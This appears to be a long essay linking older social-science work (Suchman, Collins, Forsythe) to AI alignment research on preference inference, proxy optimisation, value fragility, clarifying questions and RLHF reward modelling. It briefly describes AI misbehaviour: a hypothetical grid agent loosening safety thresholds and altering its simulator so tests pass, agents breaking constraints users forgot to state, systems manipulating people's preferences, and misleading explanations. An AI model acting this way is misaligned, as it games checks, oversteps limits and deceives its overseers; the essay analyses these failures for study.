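Suppose a copier that learned this way had to infer whether a user wanted to copy separate single pages or one three-page document. For either goal, let loading the feeder the right way have a value of 1 and the wrong way a value of 0. A noisily rational user then loads it correctly with probability e/(e + 1), or about 0.73. If the copier starts with equal probabilities for the two goals and the user loads a single page, the probability it assigns to single-page jobs rises to 73 per cent. A second single page raises this to 88 per cent and a third to 95 per cent. Suchman's user would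 have made the same mistake each time, so the copier would have assigned a steadily higher probability to a goal she didn't have. A copier whose model of people included habits from older machines could have inferred the right goal from the same evidence.

Researchers can add known habits and biases to such a model one at a time, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a system can never learn from behaviour alone which model to use. They represent a person as a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. The person's behaviour is π = p(R), and an observer who sees only π has to work out both p and R.

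They illustrate this with a hand of poker in which Alice can either call (match Bob's bet) or fold (give up the hand). She has a full house that only one possible hand could beat, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to please Bob by letting him win big and think, based on his confidence, that she will probably lose. These two reward functions are exact opposites. If Bob is bluffing, Alice either wants the money and has played competently, or wants Bob to have it and has made a mistake.

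In practice, people would watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. But this only helps if they assume that she then chooses what she wants. Without some such assumption, any set of values will fit what she did:

| Value of calling | Value of folding | How Alice chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Picks the highest value | Calls |
| −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest value | Calls |
| 0 | 0 | Calls whatever the values are | Calls |

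Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function, because for any behaviour there is a planner that produces it from every possible reward function. More observations don't help, because the proof already covers an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual response to having too many, is not enough to identify the sensible one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. The odd explanations in the table are among the simplest by this measure, since a short program can construct each one from the behaviour itself. Reversing both what a person wants and how they choose also turns a sensible account into another explanation of the same behaviour that is about equally simple. Both results assume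 a reasonable choice of programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann further conjecture that the sensible account is more complex than the odd ones, but their arguments for this are mostly qualitative. They conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that it cannot learn all of these from observation.

Suchman wrote at the start of her thesis that behaviour is "inherently subject to indefinitely many ascriptions of meaning or intent". Armstrong and Mindermann prove a stronger version of the same point and show that a preference for simplicity won't solve the problem. Neither claims to have discovered it. Suchman calls it an old problem in the study of how people understand each other, and Armstrong and Mindermann connect their version to David Hume's argument that facts about what is can never establish what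 ought to be.

In explaining her method, she tells a story that fits reward learning even better. She took it from the philosopher John Searle, who credited it to Elizabeth Anscombe. A detective follows a man around a supermarket and writes down everything he takes. If the man picks up pork chops when his wife's shopping list said bacon, an accurate detective will write "pork chops", and nothing in the notes will show that it was a mistake.

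### Conversation as a remedy

Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few assumptions about planners and rewards will let a system infer the rest from data. Suchman looked for a solution in what people do when they talk. She thought identifying someone's intention was a practical problem that people solve together as they go along, and that a better theory of intentions would not solve it for them.

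One of Suchman's examples is a doctor who asks a patient about palpitations. The patient answers that her feet don't hurt but sometimes swell. The doctor realises that the patient has misunderstood the word and explains that it means a very fast heartbeat, which the patient says she has never had. Without the correction, the conversation could have continued as though nothing had gone wrong. Suchman uses the term "repair" for noticing and fixing misunderstandings, and she argues that ordinary conversation constantly provides opportunities for it.

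Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to conversation too, because an answer to a question is another piece of behaviour. A listener learns nothing from it without assuming something about how people's answers relate to what they want. Suchman relied on assumptions like this when she treated the users' remarks to each other as evidence of what they were trying to do. Conversation is still useful, though. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about one another's motives, and infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. Suchman similarly says that communication depends on a "taken for granted but mutually accessible world". People who share these assumptions can settle a question like the one about the first page in a few seconds.

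Current language models can at least take part in such an exchange. A modern assistant with a microphone could have heard the user's question and told her to load all three pages. Suchman maintained in her second edition that her analysis applied equally to the latest attempts at conversational interfaces. Her claim is less convincing now, because she attributed much of the copier's trouble to its having only a tiny share of the evidence available to a human observer, and today's assistants can have much more.

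AI models don't reliably ask users questions when they need to. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models a tool for questioning the user and ran each through 100 sessions of simulated office work with incomplete instructions. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they asked, GPT-5.2 was on average 43 per cent of the way through its actions, and Claude was 50 per cent of the way through. Newer models have replaced all three, so the rates may have changed. Earlier tests that *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews similarly found that agents tended to make up missing information, and that ten language models asked too few questions, especially in longer conversations.

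In October 2026, Huang, Li and colleagues estimated in *AM-Bench* how much asking could help. They wrote six incomplete versions of each of 48 computer tasks, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. They ran five models, each with four harnesses (the software that manages a model's tools and context), for a total of 20,160 runs. They recorded whether the agent completed the original task and, separately, whether it obeyed the original constraints.

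When the goal was unclear, completion fell by 57.2 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask. When the constraints were unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance fell by 73 points. One version of a scheduling task, for example, left out a restriction on what the agent could access. Users will often forget to mention a rule that matters to them, so these cases are worth testing, even if it may seem unfair to penalise an agent for breaking a rule nobody gave it. The result also resembles the garden path, because the agent finishes the job and the user may have no reason to suspect a misunderstanding.

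Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated the value of an answer. They replaced the score of each run that contained a question with the same system's average score on the complete version of the task. This estimate is generous because it assumes that the user's reply would supply everything that was missing. Most of the constraint violations still remained, which implies that agents seldom asked in the runs where they broke a constraint. An agent can carry on without noticing that a constraint is missing, but it has difficulty continuing without a clear goal.

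Telling models to ask more doesn't solve this. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that prompted models either questioned every request or asked things too vague to recover the missing information. They trained a model by rewarding each question according to how much the user's reply raised the probability of the correct answer, with a separate reward for asking only when the request was ambiguous. The trained model did better than earlier methods on three question-answering tests, but this training required researchers to know the right answers and which requests were ambiguous. Extra questions also take up the user's time. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), performance on software tasks often levelled off or declined as the number of questions rose, and a model trained to ask useful questions matched GPT-5 while asking an average of 3.0, compared with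 GPT-5's 5.1.

Clarifying questions are therefore only a partial answer to Suchman. The doctor had no reason to ask in advance whether the patient knew what palpitations were, and she discovered the misunderstanding only because the reply made no sense. Most of these studies measure whether a model asks about a gap in its instructions. We learn much less from them about whether it would notice, halfway through a job, that it and the user had been talking about different things.

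### How much Suchman foresaw

Suchman described this failure well. The copier's program attributed a plan to its users that matched everything it could detect, and its responses led them to believe they were doing the right thing. The comparison isn't perfect, because the program did not learn anyone's goals. Users entered their goals, and the designers wrote the plans.

She also identified the cause, most clearly in her general remark about indefinitely many ascriptions of intent, which matches the identification problem. In her case study of the copier, she mostly attributes the failures to the machine's limited access to the user's situation. A designer who read only that part might conclude that the copier needed a camera, but Armstrong and Mindermann's problem would remain even if the machine could observe everything the person did.

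She did not anticipate that the problem might become more serious in more capable systems, and one passage suggests the opposite. In discussing how to tell whether a machine is intelligent, she says that meaningful action may prove too hard to simulate without deep understanding, and that this "will defend us against false impressions of success". Her own garden path example had already given a small false impression of success, though it lasted only until the second page. An agent that completes a long task while breaking a rule the user forgot to mention could give a much more convincing false impression.

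Armstrong and Mindermann expected failures from badly chosen rewards to become more frequent and serious as systems took on harder tasks with less supervision. They also described a danger that has no equivalent in the photocopier study. For a system meant to satisfy someone's preferences, changing the person's behaviour may be easier than serving the preferences they already have. Their mildest example is a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then infers from their purchases that they must really like the product.

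## Tacit knowledge and fragile values

Harry Collins found that published articles weren't enough for physicists to reproduce a device that other physicists had already built. These physicists should have had a much easier time than Suchman's newcomers did with the copier.

Collins concluded that some of the builders' knowledge was tacit, meaning they could act on it but had not stated it and perhaps never could. Alignment researchers later made a similar-sounding claim, that a designer who leaves one thing out of a machine's goals may lose almost everything of value. How close the claims are depends on why things go unstated and what happens to them afterwards.

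### Copying a laser

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the transversely excited atmospheric (TEA) laser, a carbon dioxide laser that ran at atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had got a gas laser to work above about half that pressure, because the electricity tended to arc through the gas instead of spreading evenly. The laser was neither large nor expensive, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

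In the summer of 1971, Collins (1974, *The TEA Set*) found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and he later interviewed scientists at the North American laboratories that had passed the technique on. Nobody he spoke to had built one from written sources alone, even with internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned people with a working laser, or exchanged staff with them. One visit was often not enough. A laboratory would build its laser, find that it didn't work, and go back with more questions.

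Collins heard of two attempts to learn to build the laser from an intermediary who "had all the particulars" but had never built one. Both attempts failed.

Secrecy explains part of this. One scientist said he always told the truth, but not the whole truth. In other cases the builders left something out because it didn't occur to them that anyone needed to hear it. Collins gives an example in Physics Today's *Q&A*. The laser's large, heavy capacitor, which stores electric charge, had to sit close to the top electrode. Anyone who had been to another laboratory would build a metal frame to hold it there. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put it on the bench, which would make the lead to the electrode too long for the laser to work. The diagram correctly showed which parts connect, but circuit diagrams don't show how long the wires are.

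The builders could also be wrong about their own laser. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried to follow this advice found the work impossible. But another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. One researcher told Collins that he had four conflicting theories of how the device operated, so even a perfectly open and patient builder could not have written a complete manual.

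The study covered one device in about a dozen laboratories, and Collins admitted that a new experimental technique was probably an unusually good case for his argument. He also allowed that a laboratory might some day build the device from published sources alone. One American group was trying this with an article that included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. The group first phoned the authors to check the measurements, then decided to make the electrodes out of a different material.

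He extended the claim beyond lasers to all knowledge, which he wrote rests partly on tacit rules that "may be impossible to formulate in principle". His example was algebra. A teacher can tell a pupil to collect the x's on one side and change the sign of any term that moves across. But the pupil also has to know that x means the same thing in chalk as in ink, that it may be a different number in the next problem, and that a capital X is sometimes a different symbol. Anyone who tried to write all this down would end up listing every past use of x, and the list still wouldn't determine the next use.

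However, the laser example doesn't support the words "in principle", because the length of a wire is easy to write down once somebody realises that it matters.

### Three reasons for leaving something unsaid

Collins applied the argument to AI in *Artificial Experts* (1990). An expert system is roughly like a laboratory that has only the articles, since it receives only what a specialist managed to put into words. But he had not yet distinguished the reasons why some knowledge is not put into words. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers, he concedes that all his earlier writings on the subject had conflated three kinds of tacit knowledge. He distinguished them in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010).

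Relational tacit knowledge goes unstated only because somebody is keeping a secret or doesn't realise what the other person needs to know. People can put it into words, at least a bit at a time, and Collins now thinks a lot of what the laser builders knew was of this kind. Somatic tacit knowledge lies in the body, as with balancing on a bicycle, and he believes science could spell this out too. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, like the rules of its language, and he sees no way of making it explicit. Taber, who reviewed the book, explains that Collins regards individuals as parasites who feed on knowledge located in the society around them.

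Most skills involve more than one kind of tacit knowledge. A cyclist needs balance, but also has to know what drivers in that city expect a cyclist to do. Collins thinks machines could do much of a master baker's work, but could not judge how imperfect an acceptable loaf can be. He also discusses a martial artist who could win by smashing the opponent's head with a baseball bat. This would not be a right move, because other people set the criteria.

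The bat could also serve as an example of specification gaming, with "defeat your opponent" as the specification. A rule against bats would still allow an attack with a chair, and a rule against weapons would still allow poison. Everyone at the club knows that none of these is allowed, although nobody has written a list of them.

This is why collective knowledge matters more to alignment than the other categories in Collins's scheme. A physicist who doesn't know how long a wire should be can find out by experiment, because the laser either works or doesn't. How lopsided a loaf may be depends on what bakers and customers would accept, which no experiment on bread can reveal. Bakers and customers may not know what they would accept until they see the loaf, and they may accept something else in ten years. Values and norms mostly depend on people's judgments in the same way.

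Collins says that nobody can make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", but he has no proof that it's impossible, and he allows that some genius might produce a scientific explanation of social life tomorrow. He knows of no method, though, and doubts that small steps from present knowledge will lead to one.

### Losing one value

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about alignment, came to the subject by asking what a very powerful machine would do with nearly correct values. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail.

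Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine a mind that has almost every human value but doesn't dislike repetition. It finds the best possible experience and replays it forever. Another mind pursues all the right feelings but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has made discoveries, found love and helped its friends while doing none of these things. A third example is a machine that cares about everything humans value except conscious experience. It makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy, though Yudkowsky says he isn't sure such a machine is possible.

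Yudkowsky thinks more than one of these omissions would be fatal, though not necessarily all of them. He argues that an intelligent mind need not get bored, because an efficient agent explores just enough to find a good option and then keeps choosing it. In his view, wanting novelty for its own sake is a peculiarity that evolution happened to give humans.

His vivid examples illustrate his claim but don't show that it is true. He more or less admits this, saying that the argument depends on about three-quarters of his earlier posts and that here he will "just deliver the conclusion".

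### An example with nine units

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) later proved something similar in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each, but resources are limited, so the attributes can't all increase forever. The person gives a robot a proxy, a formula that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot maximizes the proxy.

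Suppose 9 units of a resource are divided among three goods, in amounts a, b and c, and the true value of the division is ln a + ln b + ln c. Each extra unit of a good is then worth less than the one before, and the total value falls without limit as any one of the amounts approaches zero. The best division is 3 units of each good, which has a value of 3 ln 3, or about 3.30.

The designer forgets c and asks the robot to maximise ln a + ln b. At the start, c has 7 units and the other goods have 1 each. The robot gradually moves resources out of c and shares them equally between a and b.

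| a and b, each | c | Proxy: ln a + ln b | True value: ln a + ln b + ln c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0 | 1.95 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.20 | 3.30 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| 4.45 | 0.1 | 2.99 | 0.68 |
| 4.4995 | 0.001 | 3.01 | −3.90 |

The proxy works well at first. The robot takes resources from a good that has too many, and the true value rises until the resources are divided equally. A designer who tested the robot up to this point would be very pleased with it. After that, the true value falls while the proxy keeps rising. Between the last two rows, the proxy gains about 0.02 and the true value drops by 4.58. The proxy can never exceed 2 ln 4.5 (about 3.01), but the true value can fall without limit.

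A weak robot that stopped when c reached 1 would leave the designer better off than at the start, but a stronger robot with the same formula would be a disaster.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's changes ever settle on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its minimum. If any of c were left, the robot could trade it for more of a or b and raise its score. Their main theorem gives the conditions under which the loss is guaranteed to exceed any chosen limit, whatever incomplete proxy the designer picks. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable, and some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to do harm. The nine-unit example meets both conditions if each good is measured by its logarithm, which has no lowest value.

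The size of the loss depends heavily on that second condition. If the true value were simply a + b + c, forgetting c would not lower the total, which would still be 9. If it were √a + √b + √c, the best score would be 5.20 and the robot would reach 4.24, a loss of 18 per cent. Values are fragile when plenty of one thing can't make up for having none of another. This seems plausible for conscious experience but less so for, say, variety in architecture. The theorem doesn't establish which human values behave like logarithms.

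A proxy can go badly wrong even when it leaves nothing out. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy gives a large reward for the real goal and a small one for an intermediate stage. After reaching the goal, the agent must spend a very long time in a state with little reward, so it scores better on the proxy by staying at the intermediate stage permanently. A designer would have to get the weights right as well as the list of what to reward. That requires deciding how much of something is enough, which Collins says the baking machine can't do.

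### How the two explanations fit together

Collins offers a reason why the list of values stays incomplete. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell mostly assume that it does, citing the limits of engineering and of human thought, and work out what optimisation then does to the values left out. Both explanations are needed. If people could write down everything they valued, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem would not apply. Without strong optimisation by machines, an incomplete list would be about as harmless as a baker's incomplete instructions to an apprentice.

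An omission is also harder for the robot's designer to notice. When the physicists were missing a detail, their laser didn't work, so they noticed and telephoned for help. The designer of the robot with the nine units sees rising scores and, at first, real improvements, and so has no reason to ask for help.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do find that continued communication, like the laboratories' telephone calls, would help. In their model, the person can replace the proxy at regular intervals, each time naming the attributes that matter most at that point. The person is then sure to gain, as long as the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. The laboratories learned in a similar way. Nobody had to state everything in advance, because they learned from each failure what to ask about next.

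### The frame problem

All of this assumes that somebody can say what the attributes are. AI researchers met a version of that difficulty long before alignment was a field. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named it the frame problem, or how a system works out what its actions change and what stays the same. A robot that pushes a box into another room has to know that the box has moved, that the lamp on it has moved too, and that the walls are still the same colour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett later broadened the question to how a system decides which of the world's facts matter to what it is doing. Suchman asked much the same question about lists of common sense.

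Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, applies the problem to values. He argues that any fixed encoding of values will eventually stop fitting the world, because the AI system itself will create situations that its designers couldn't have considered. His best example is honesty. Once millions of people write with AI, whether a person or a machine wrote a given text becomes an ethical question, and an earlier definition of honesty doesn't cover it.

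Another of Spizzirri's examples is less convincing. Designers train a system to be transparent, meaning it should explain itself clearly, and it learns to give clear explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answers. Spizzirri says that the concept of transparency has split in two, and that nobody could have encoded a distinction that didn't exist yet. But people already knew the difference between a clear explanation and a true one. The designers wanted true explanations and didn't think to say so, much as the laser builders didn't think to mention the wire.

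He doesn't think updating the encoding is enough, because the system's own actions would keep changing the target. The result about replacing proxies suggests that this may be too pessimistic. In that model, harm depends on how fast the robot changes the world compared with how fast people respond, and a slow enough robot does none. The collective knowledge Collins describes also changes, and bakers keep up with it.

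### How much a designer would have to convey

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to calculate how much people would have to include in a fixed objective that scores only outcomes to avoid the trouble caused by what they leave out. They picture an agent that maintains the software for a power grid and scores well if there are few outages and the software passes its simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The danger comes from the agent's competence, since an agent that acted at random would be unlikely to get any change accepted.

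Under their assumptions, a safe objective must contain at least D/p bits of information about what the designer wants. D is larger when good outcomes are rarer, and p is the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer would need millions or billions of alternatives in case the first ones proved unattainable.

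The result is very different with less extreme numbers. If an agent with an arbitrary goal would score about 0.001, anything below 0.5 is a catastrophe, and p is one in a million, then D is about 4 bits and the minimum is 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. The minimum reaches terabytes for a single outcome only if good outcomes are about as rare as one in 2 to the power of several trillion. That assumption isn't absurd, since nearly every random rearrangement of the world would be bad for people, but the terabyte figure depends mostly on it.

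The calculation also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the others. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption only for outcomes in known groups of equal value, and leave other kinds of generalisation for later. But people generalise constantly, so someone who has learned that bats are unacceptable doesn't need a separate lesson about chairs. Language models seem to generalise in this way too.

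### Whether language models already know

The way language models learn is probably the most serious difficulty for both Collins and Yudkowsky. A model's training text includes far more than interviews with specialists. It is full of people arguing, complaining, apologising and explaining what somebody did wrong. If a current model is asked whether a martial artist may use a baseball bat in a sparring match, the answer will almost certainly be no, and no developer had to write that rule. Language models seem to have learned much of what Collins thought nobody could make explicit.

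Matthew Barnett used this to challenge the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), he discusses what he calls the value identification problem, which is to obtain a function that can tell people how good any outcome is. He says MIRI expected this to be hard mainly because human values were complex. Yet OpenAI's GPT-4 could already tell people which outcomes were good about as well as an average person could. He stresses that he isn't accusing MIRI of having thought AI would never understand human values. A system that merely understood them might lie or keep quiet, whereas GPT-4 gave its judgement when people asked.

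In a preface he later added to his 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky answers that he never argued that a superintelligence would find human values hard to understand or predict. He says their complexity matters because designers have to build those values into the machine's goals.

The two of them partly disagree about who said what, which is hard to settle and matters little here. Barnett has a good point that conveying values no longer seems to be the main obstacle for most everyday questions. But his function judges outcomes only about as well as an average person, and the table of nine units shows why that may not be enough. The proxy there was a good guide until the robot optimised hard for it. A function that is right about ordinary outcomes may be wrong about very strange ones, and a strong optimiser will search for outcomes that the function overrates. Barnett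 lists a version of this problem among the difficulties that people had foreseen.

A model can also know a norm and break it, as agents did in July's attack on Hugging Face. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes a middle position in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*. He agrees that a system can know what honesty means without caring about it. But today's models learn such concepts very early in their development, and he thinks this makes the concepts more likely to shape what the models are motivated to do. That seems reasonable, though nobody has measured the likelihood.

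General knowledge about people can't fill in every omission. A particular user's rule about which calendar an agent may open is what Collins calls relational knowledge, and so are the constraints missing from the tasks in *AM-Bench*. Such rules aren't in any training text, so an agent can learn them only if somebody mentions them.

Collins's theory contains an answer to the larger objection. He writes that machines can do things, but that we shouldn't speak of them as having knowledge, because they don't share our social and intentional life. By this argument, training a language model on text does not socialise it. A child who learns not to cheat has been in trouble for cheating and could lose friends over it, whereas a model has only read about such children. It may describe the norm perfectly and still have nothing that makes it follow the norm when breaking it would be to its advantage.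 Yudkowsky would presumably agree with that conclusion, but for reasons unrelated to society.

This is a weak argument about knowledge. In the same reply Collins says that if he can ride a bike, he knows how to ride a bike, whether or not he knows how he does it. By that standard a model that reliably judges what is acceptable knows what is acceptable, and Collins avoids this conclusion only by ruling machines out in advance. The argument is better when applied to motivation, because it gives a reason why good answers to moral questions might be poor evidence of good behaviour. The July incident is consistent with that. Human feedback training complicates this argument because it subjects a model to something like correction, although the correction comes from paid raters rather than people the model has to live with.

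Language models challenge one of Collins's older claims more than another. His claim that collective knowledge can't be written down as rules still stands, since nobody has managed to do it and nobody can read such rules out of a trained model either. But Collins also wrote in 1974 that skills don't pass from person to person "through the medium of the written word". This may still be true of building lasers, but enough text turned out to convey far more than he expected about how to judge what people would find rude, unfair or cruel.

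### Judging Collins's foresight

Collins did not describe the failure that worries alignment researchers. The laboratories he studied followed incomplete instructions and built a laser that did nothing, whereas the robot with nine units does its job very well. His baseball bat example comes closest, but it is from his reply to the reviewers, which he wrote after both his 2010 book and Yudkowsky's essay.

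By 1974 he had argued that some of the rules people live by may be impossible to formulate, which explains more fully than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do why a list of values would stay incomplete. He deserves less credit than this suggests, because his evidence at the time came largely from knowledge that people could have stated, and he didn't separate out the kind that matters most for values until 2010. Also, if models can pick up so much from text, unstated knowledge may be a smaller part of the alignment problem than it seemed when people had to enter every rule by hand. The rest of the problem is the effect of optimisation, which he didn't discuss at all.

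His theory is misleading about what happens as machines become more capable. If a machine can acquire collective knowledge only by joining a community, then a machine that became really good at human tasks would have picked up the community's norms along the way. But in the models of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell and of Marklund and colleagues, a machine can become extremely competent while its objective stays as incomplete as it was at the start.

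## Knowledge engineering and training on human feedback

Collins had a theory about why specialists can't say everything they know. Forsythe went to laboratories and watched how engineers questioned specialists to try to get that knowledge. Developers of language models still question people and build the answers into a machine, though they now usually ask which of two outputs is better. Much of what Forsythe noticed about the interviews also applies to these comparisons, but asking for comparisons avoids one of her main criticisms.

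### Forsythe's fieldwork

Forsythe did her fieldwork in several academic laboratories, combining observation with interviews. At Stanford's Knowledge Systems Laboratory she worked with Bruce Buchanan, who had helped build MYCIN. Their project used anthropological methods to study knowledge elicitation, the stage at which engineers get specialists to explain what they know. In *Knowledge acquisition for expert systems*, Forsythe and Buchanan (1989) traced some mistakes to poor interviewing and others to how engineers thought about knowledge.

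She returned to the engineers' idea of knowledge in a 1993 paper, *Engineering Knowledge*. Roy's *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, an essay for an MIT course on the history of computing, summarises the paper as a series of contrasts between engineers and social scientists. The engineers found it almost obvious what knowledge was. They thought it was something in an expert's head that novices lacked, that it worked like a set of formal rules, and that it was equally valid everywhere. Social scientists thought that much of it depended on the expert's workplace and culture.

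The engineers' methods make sense if they were right that all the knowledge is in experts' heads and is the same everywhere. They could then get it through interviews, without visiting the workplace, and one expert would be enough. Most of the systems did rely on just one. But interviews mostly collect what experts are conscious of doing. An anthropologist would also have watched the experts at work and compared what they did with what they said.

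Forsythe's other 1993 paper, *The construction of work in artificial intelligence*, examines how the engineers described their own jobs. They used the word "work" selectively, systematically leaving out the social and routine parts. She argued that they were just as selective when they studied the work of the specialists their systems were supposed to imitate.

Suppose an engineer asks a physician how she identifies an infection. She describes the stain, the culture and the patient's fever. She doesn't mention that she calls the laboratory when a result looks odd, because she doesn't think of the call as part of the diagnosis. An engineer who doesn't count his own phone calls as work probably won't ask about hers. The finished system has no rule for doubting a laboratory result, so it treats the result from a contaminated sample as a fact about the patient.

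Expert systems often performed well on the cases their rules covered and very badly just beyond them. Engineers said that a system could "fall off the knowledge cliff", and they considered this a purely technical problem. Forsythe thought the builders' unstated assumptions were also partly responsible. If she was right, adding more rules from the same kind of interview would help with some cases but keep leaving out the same kind of work.

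Forsythe had better evidence that engineers left things out than that these omissions caused the failures. She could see the omissions in the laboratory, but a program without common sense might have failed on unfamiliar cases even if its builders had spent a year following physicians around a hospital. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to build one system from interviews and another from observation, then test both on the same unfamiliar cases. Forsythe claimed only that nontechnical factors contributed to the problem.

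She also studied a computer system that explained migraine to patients. AcaWiki's summary of her collected essays, *Studying Those Who Study Us*, lists how values and expectations become embedded in technology as one of the study's questions. The study's subtitle refers to "hidden cultural assumptions" in the system. Here the builders' assumptions also affect what they think users want. A neurologist asked what patients need to know might list triggers and drugs, while a patient might mostly want to know whether her headaches mean a brain tumour. A system could explain the triggers and drugs perfectly and still not answer her question.

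### Objections to her account

Some of Forsythe's criticisms were already familiar to the people she criticised. *First generation expert systems* (1988), a review of the field's methods, criticised builders' tendency to overvalue textbooks and experts' own claims about how they solved problems. In *How to apply the anthropological technique of participant observation to knowledge acquisition*, Meyer (1992), who worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory, explained how engineers could join experts at work to learn about behaviour that the experts were unaware of. MYCIN's builders had also stopped asking physicians to recite what they knew.

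James Fleck, another scholar of technology, responded to Forsythe's account of the engineers in *Knowing Engineers?*, and she replied in *STS (Re)constructs Anthropology* (STS is short for science and technology studies). AcaWiki says that Fleck made claims about her writing and that the exchange shows her to be an "unabashedly critical scholar".

Roy objects that Forsythe studied too narrow a group. Elsewhere in AI, Randall Davis and colleagues had described a computer's representation of knowledge, in a 1993 paper, as a substitute for the real thing and a commitment to a particular view of what exists, and they accepted that it would always leave things out. Roy thinks Forsythe's engineers got a cruder idea of knowledge from their tools because they spent their days writing rules, whereas Forsythe mostly stresses how engineers built their own assumptions into those tools.

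Both could be true, and Roy's point also applies to newer methods. A developer whose training method accepts only comparisons may come to think that comparisons can measure human values.

### From comparisons to scores

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides the simplest version of human feedback training into four steps:

1. People rank several outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness.
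2. If several people ranked the same outputs, the developers combine their rankings.
3. The developers use the rankings to train a second model, called the reward model, which can give any output a score.
4. They adjust the language model so that it becomes more likely to produce outputs with high scores.

The standard formula for the third step is the Bradley–Terry model. If outputs A and B have scores s(A) and s(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

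P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B))).

This is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives A a probability of about 0.88. The formula treats raters as "noisily rational", like the copier users in the earlier example.

Suppose 100 people compare the same two answers, and 60 prefer A. Training adjusts the scores to make these votes as likely as possible, which happens when the formula gives a probability of 0.6 that a person prefers A. The odds are then e^(s(A) − s(B)) = 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the difference between the scores is ln 1.5, or about 0.405.

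Many states of opinion could produce those votes. If the answers were two pleasant birthday messages, every rater might hesitate and have a 60 per cent chance of choosing A. If a teenager had asked for help hiding a relationship from her parents, 60 raters might firmly believe that the assistant should refuse and 40 might just as firmly believe that it should help. The reward model learns a difference of 0.405 in both cases.

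A developer could distinguish these cases by giving the same people ten similar comparisons. Each hesitant rater would choose the answer that resembles A about six times, while each of the others would choose it every time or never. But the developer would have to record who made each choice, and a formula that gives each answer a single score cannot represent that information.

The final step can make the disagreement matter much more. Developers usually penalise the language model for moving too far from its earlier version. Suppose A and B are the only possible answers, and the model was equally likely to give either before this step. Under the usual penalty, ideal training would multiply the odds of A by e^(0.405/β), where β is the strength of the penalty.

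| Strength of penalty (β) | Odds of A to B after training | Chance that the model gives A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% |

With a penalty of 1, the model's answers reproduce the raters' split. With a penalty of 0.1, the model gives A about 98 per cent of the time from the same votes. This shift is harmless for the birthday messages, since nobody had a strong preference, but for the teenager's question it means the model almost always gives an answer that 40 per cent of the raters firmly reject.

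### What raters are for

Whether the developer should worry about those 40 people depends on why they were asked. Coyne distinguishes three roles that raters can play and finds that researchers often mix them without saying so.

In the role he calls extension, raters stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every case. The designers may overrule them freely. If 40 raters disagree with the designers about the teenager, the raters have made a mistake, and the designers can catch such mistakes by comparing the raters' answers with some of their own.

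Raters can also provide evidence. If the developer wants to know whether an answer is factually true, a majority of competent people may be more reliable than any one of them, and it can make sense to record only which side won. But if the developer wants to know what a community finds offensive, the 60 to 40 split is the finding, and recording only that A won would lose it.

Coyne calls the third role authority. The raters act as a "mini-legislature", and their decision gives developers a reason to follow it even if they think it is wrong. This requires that the raters be a random or representative group and that the developers have agreed to be bound by the decision. Majority rule might then be a fair way to settle the teenager's question, especially if people in the minority have a chance to win other votes.

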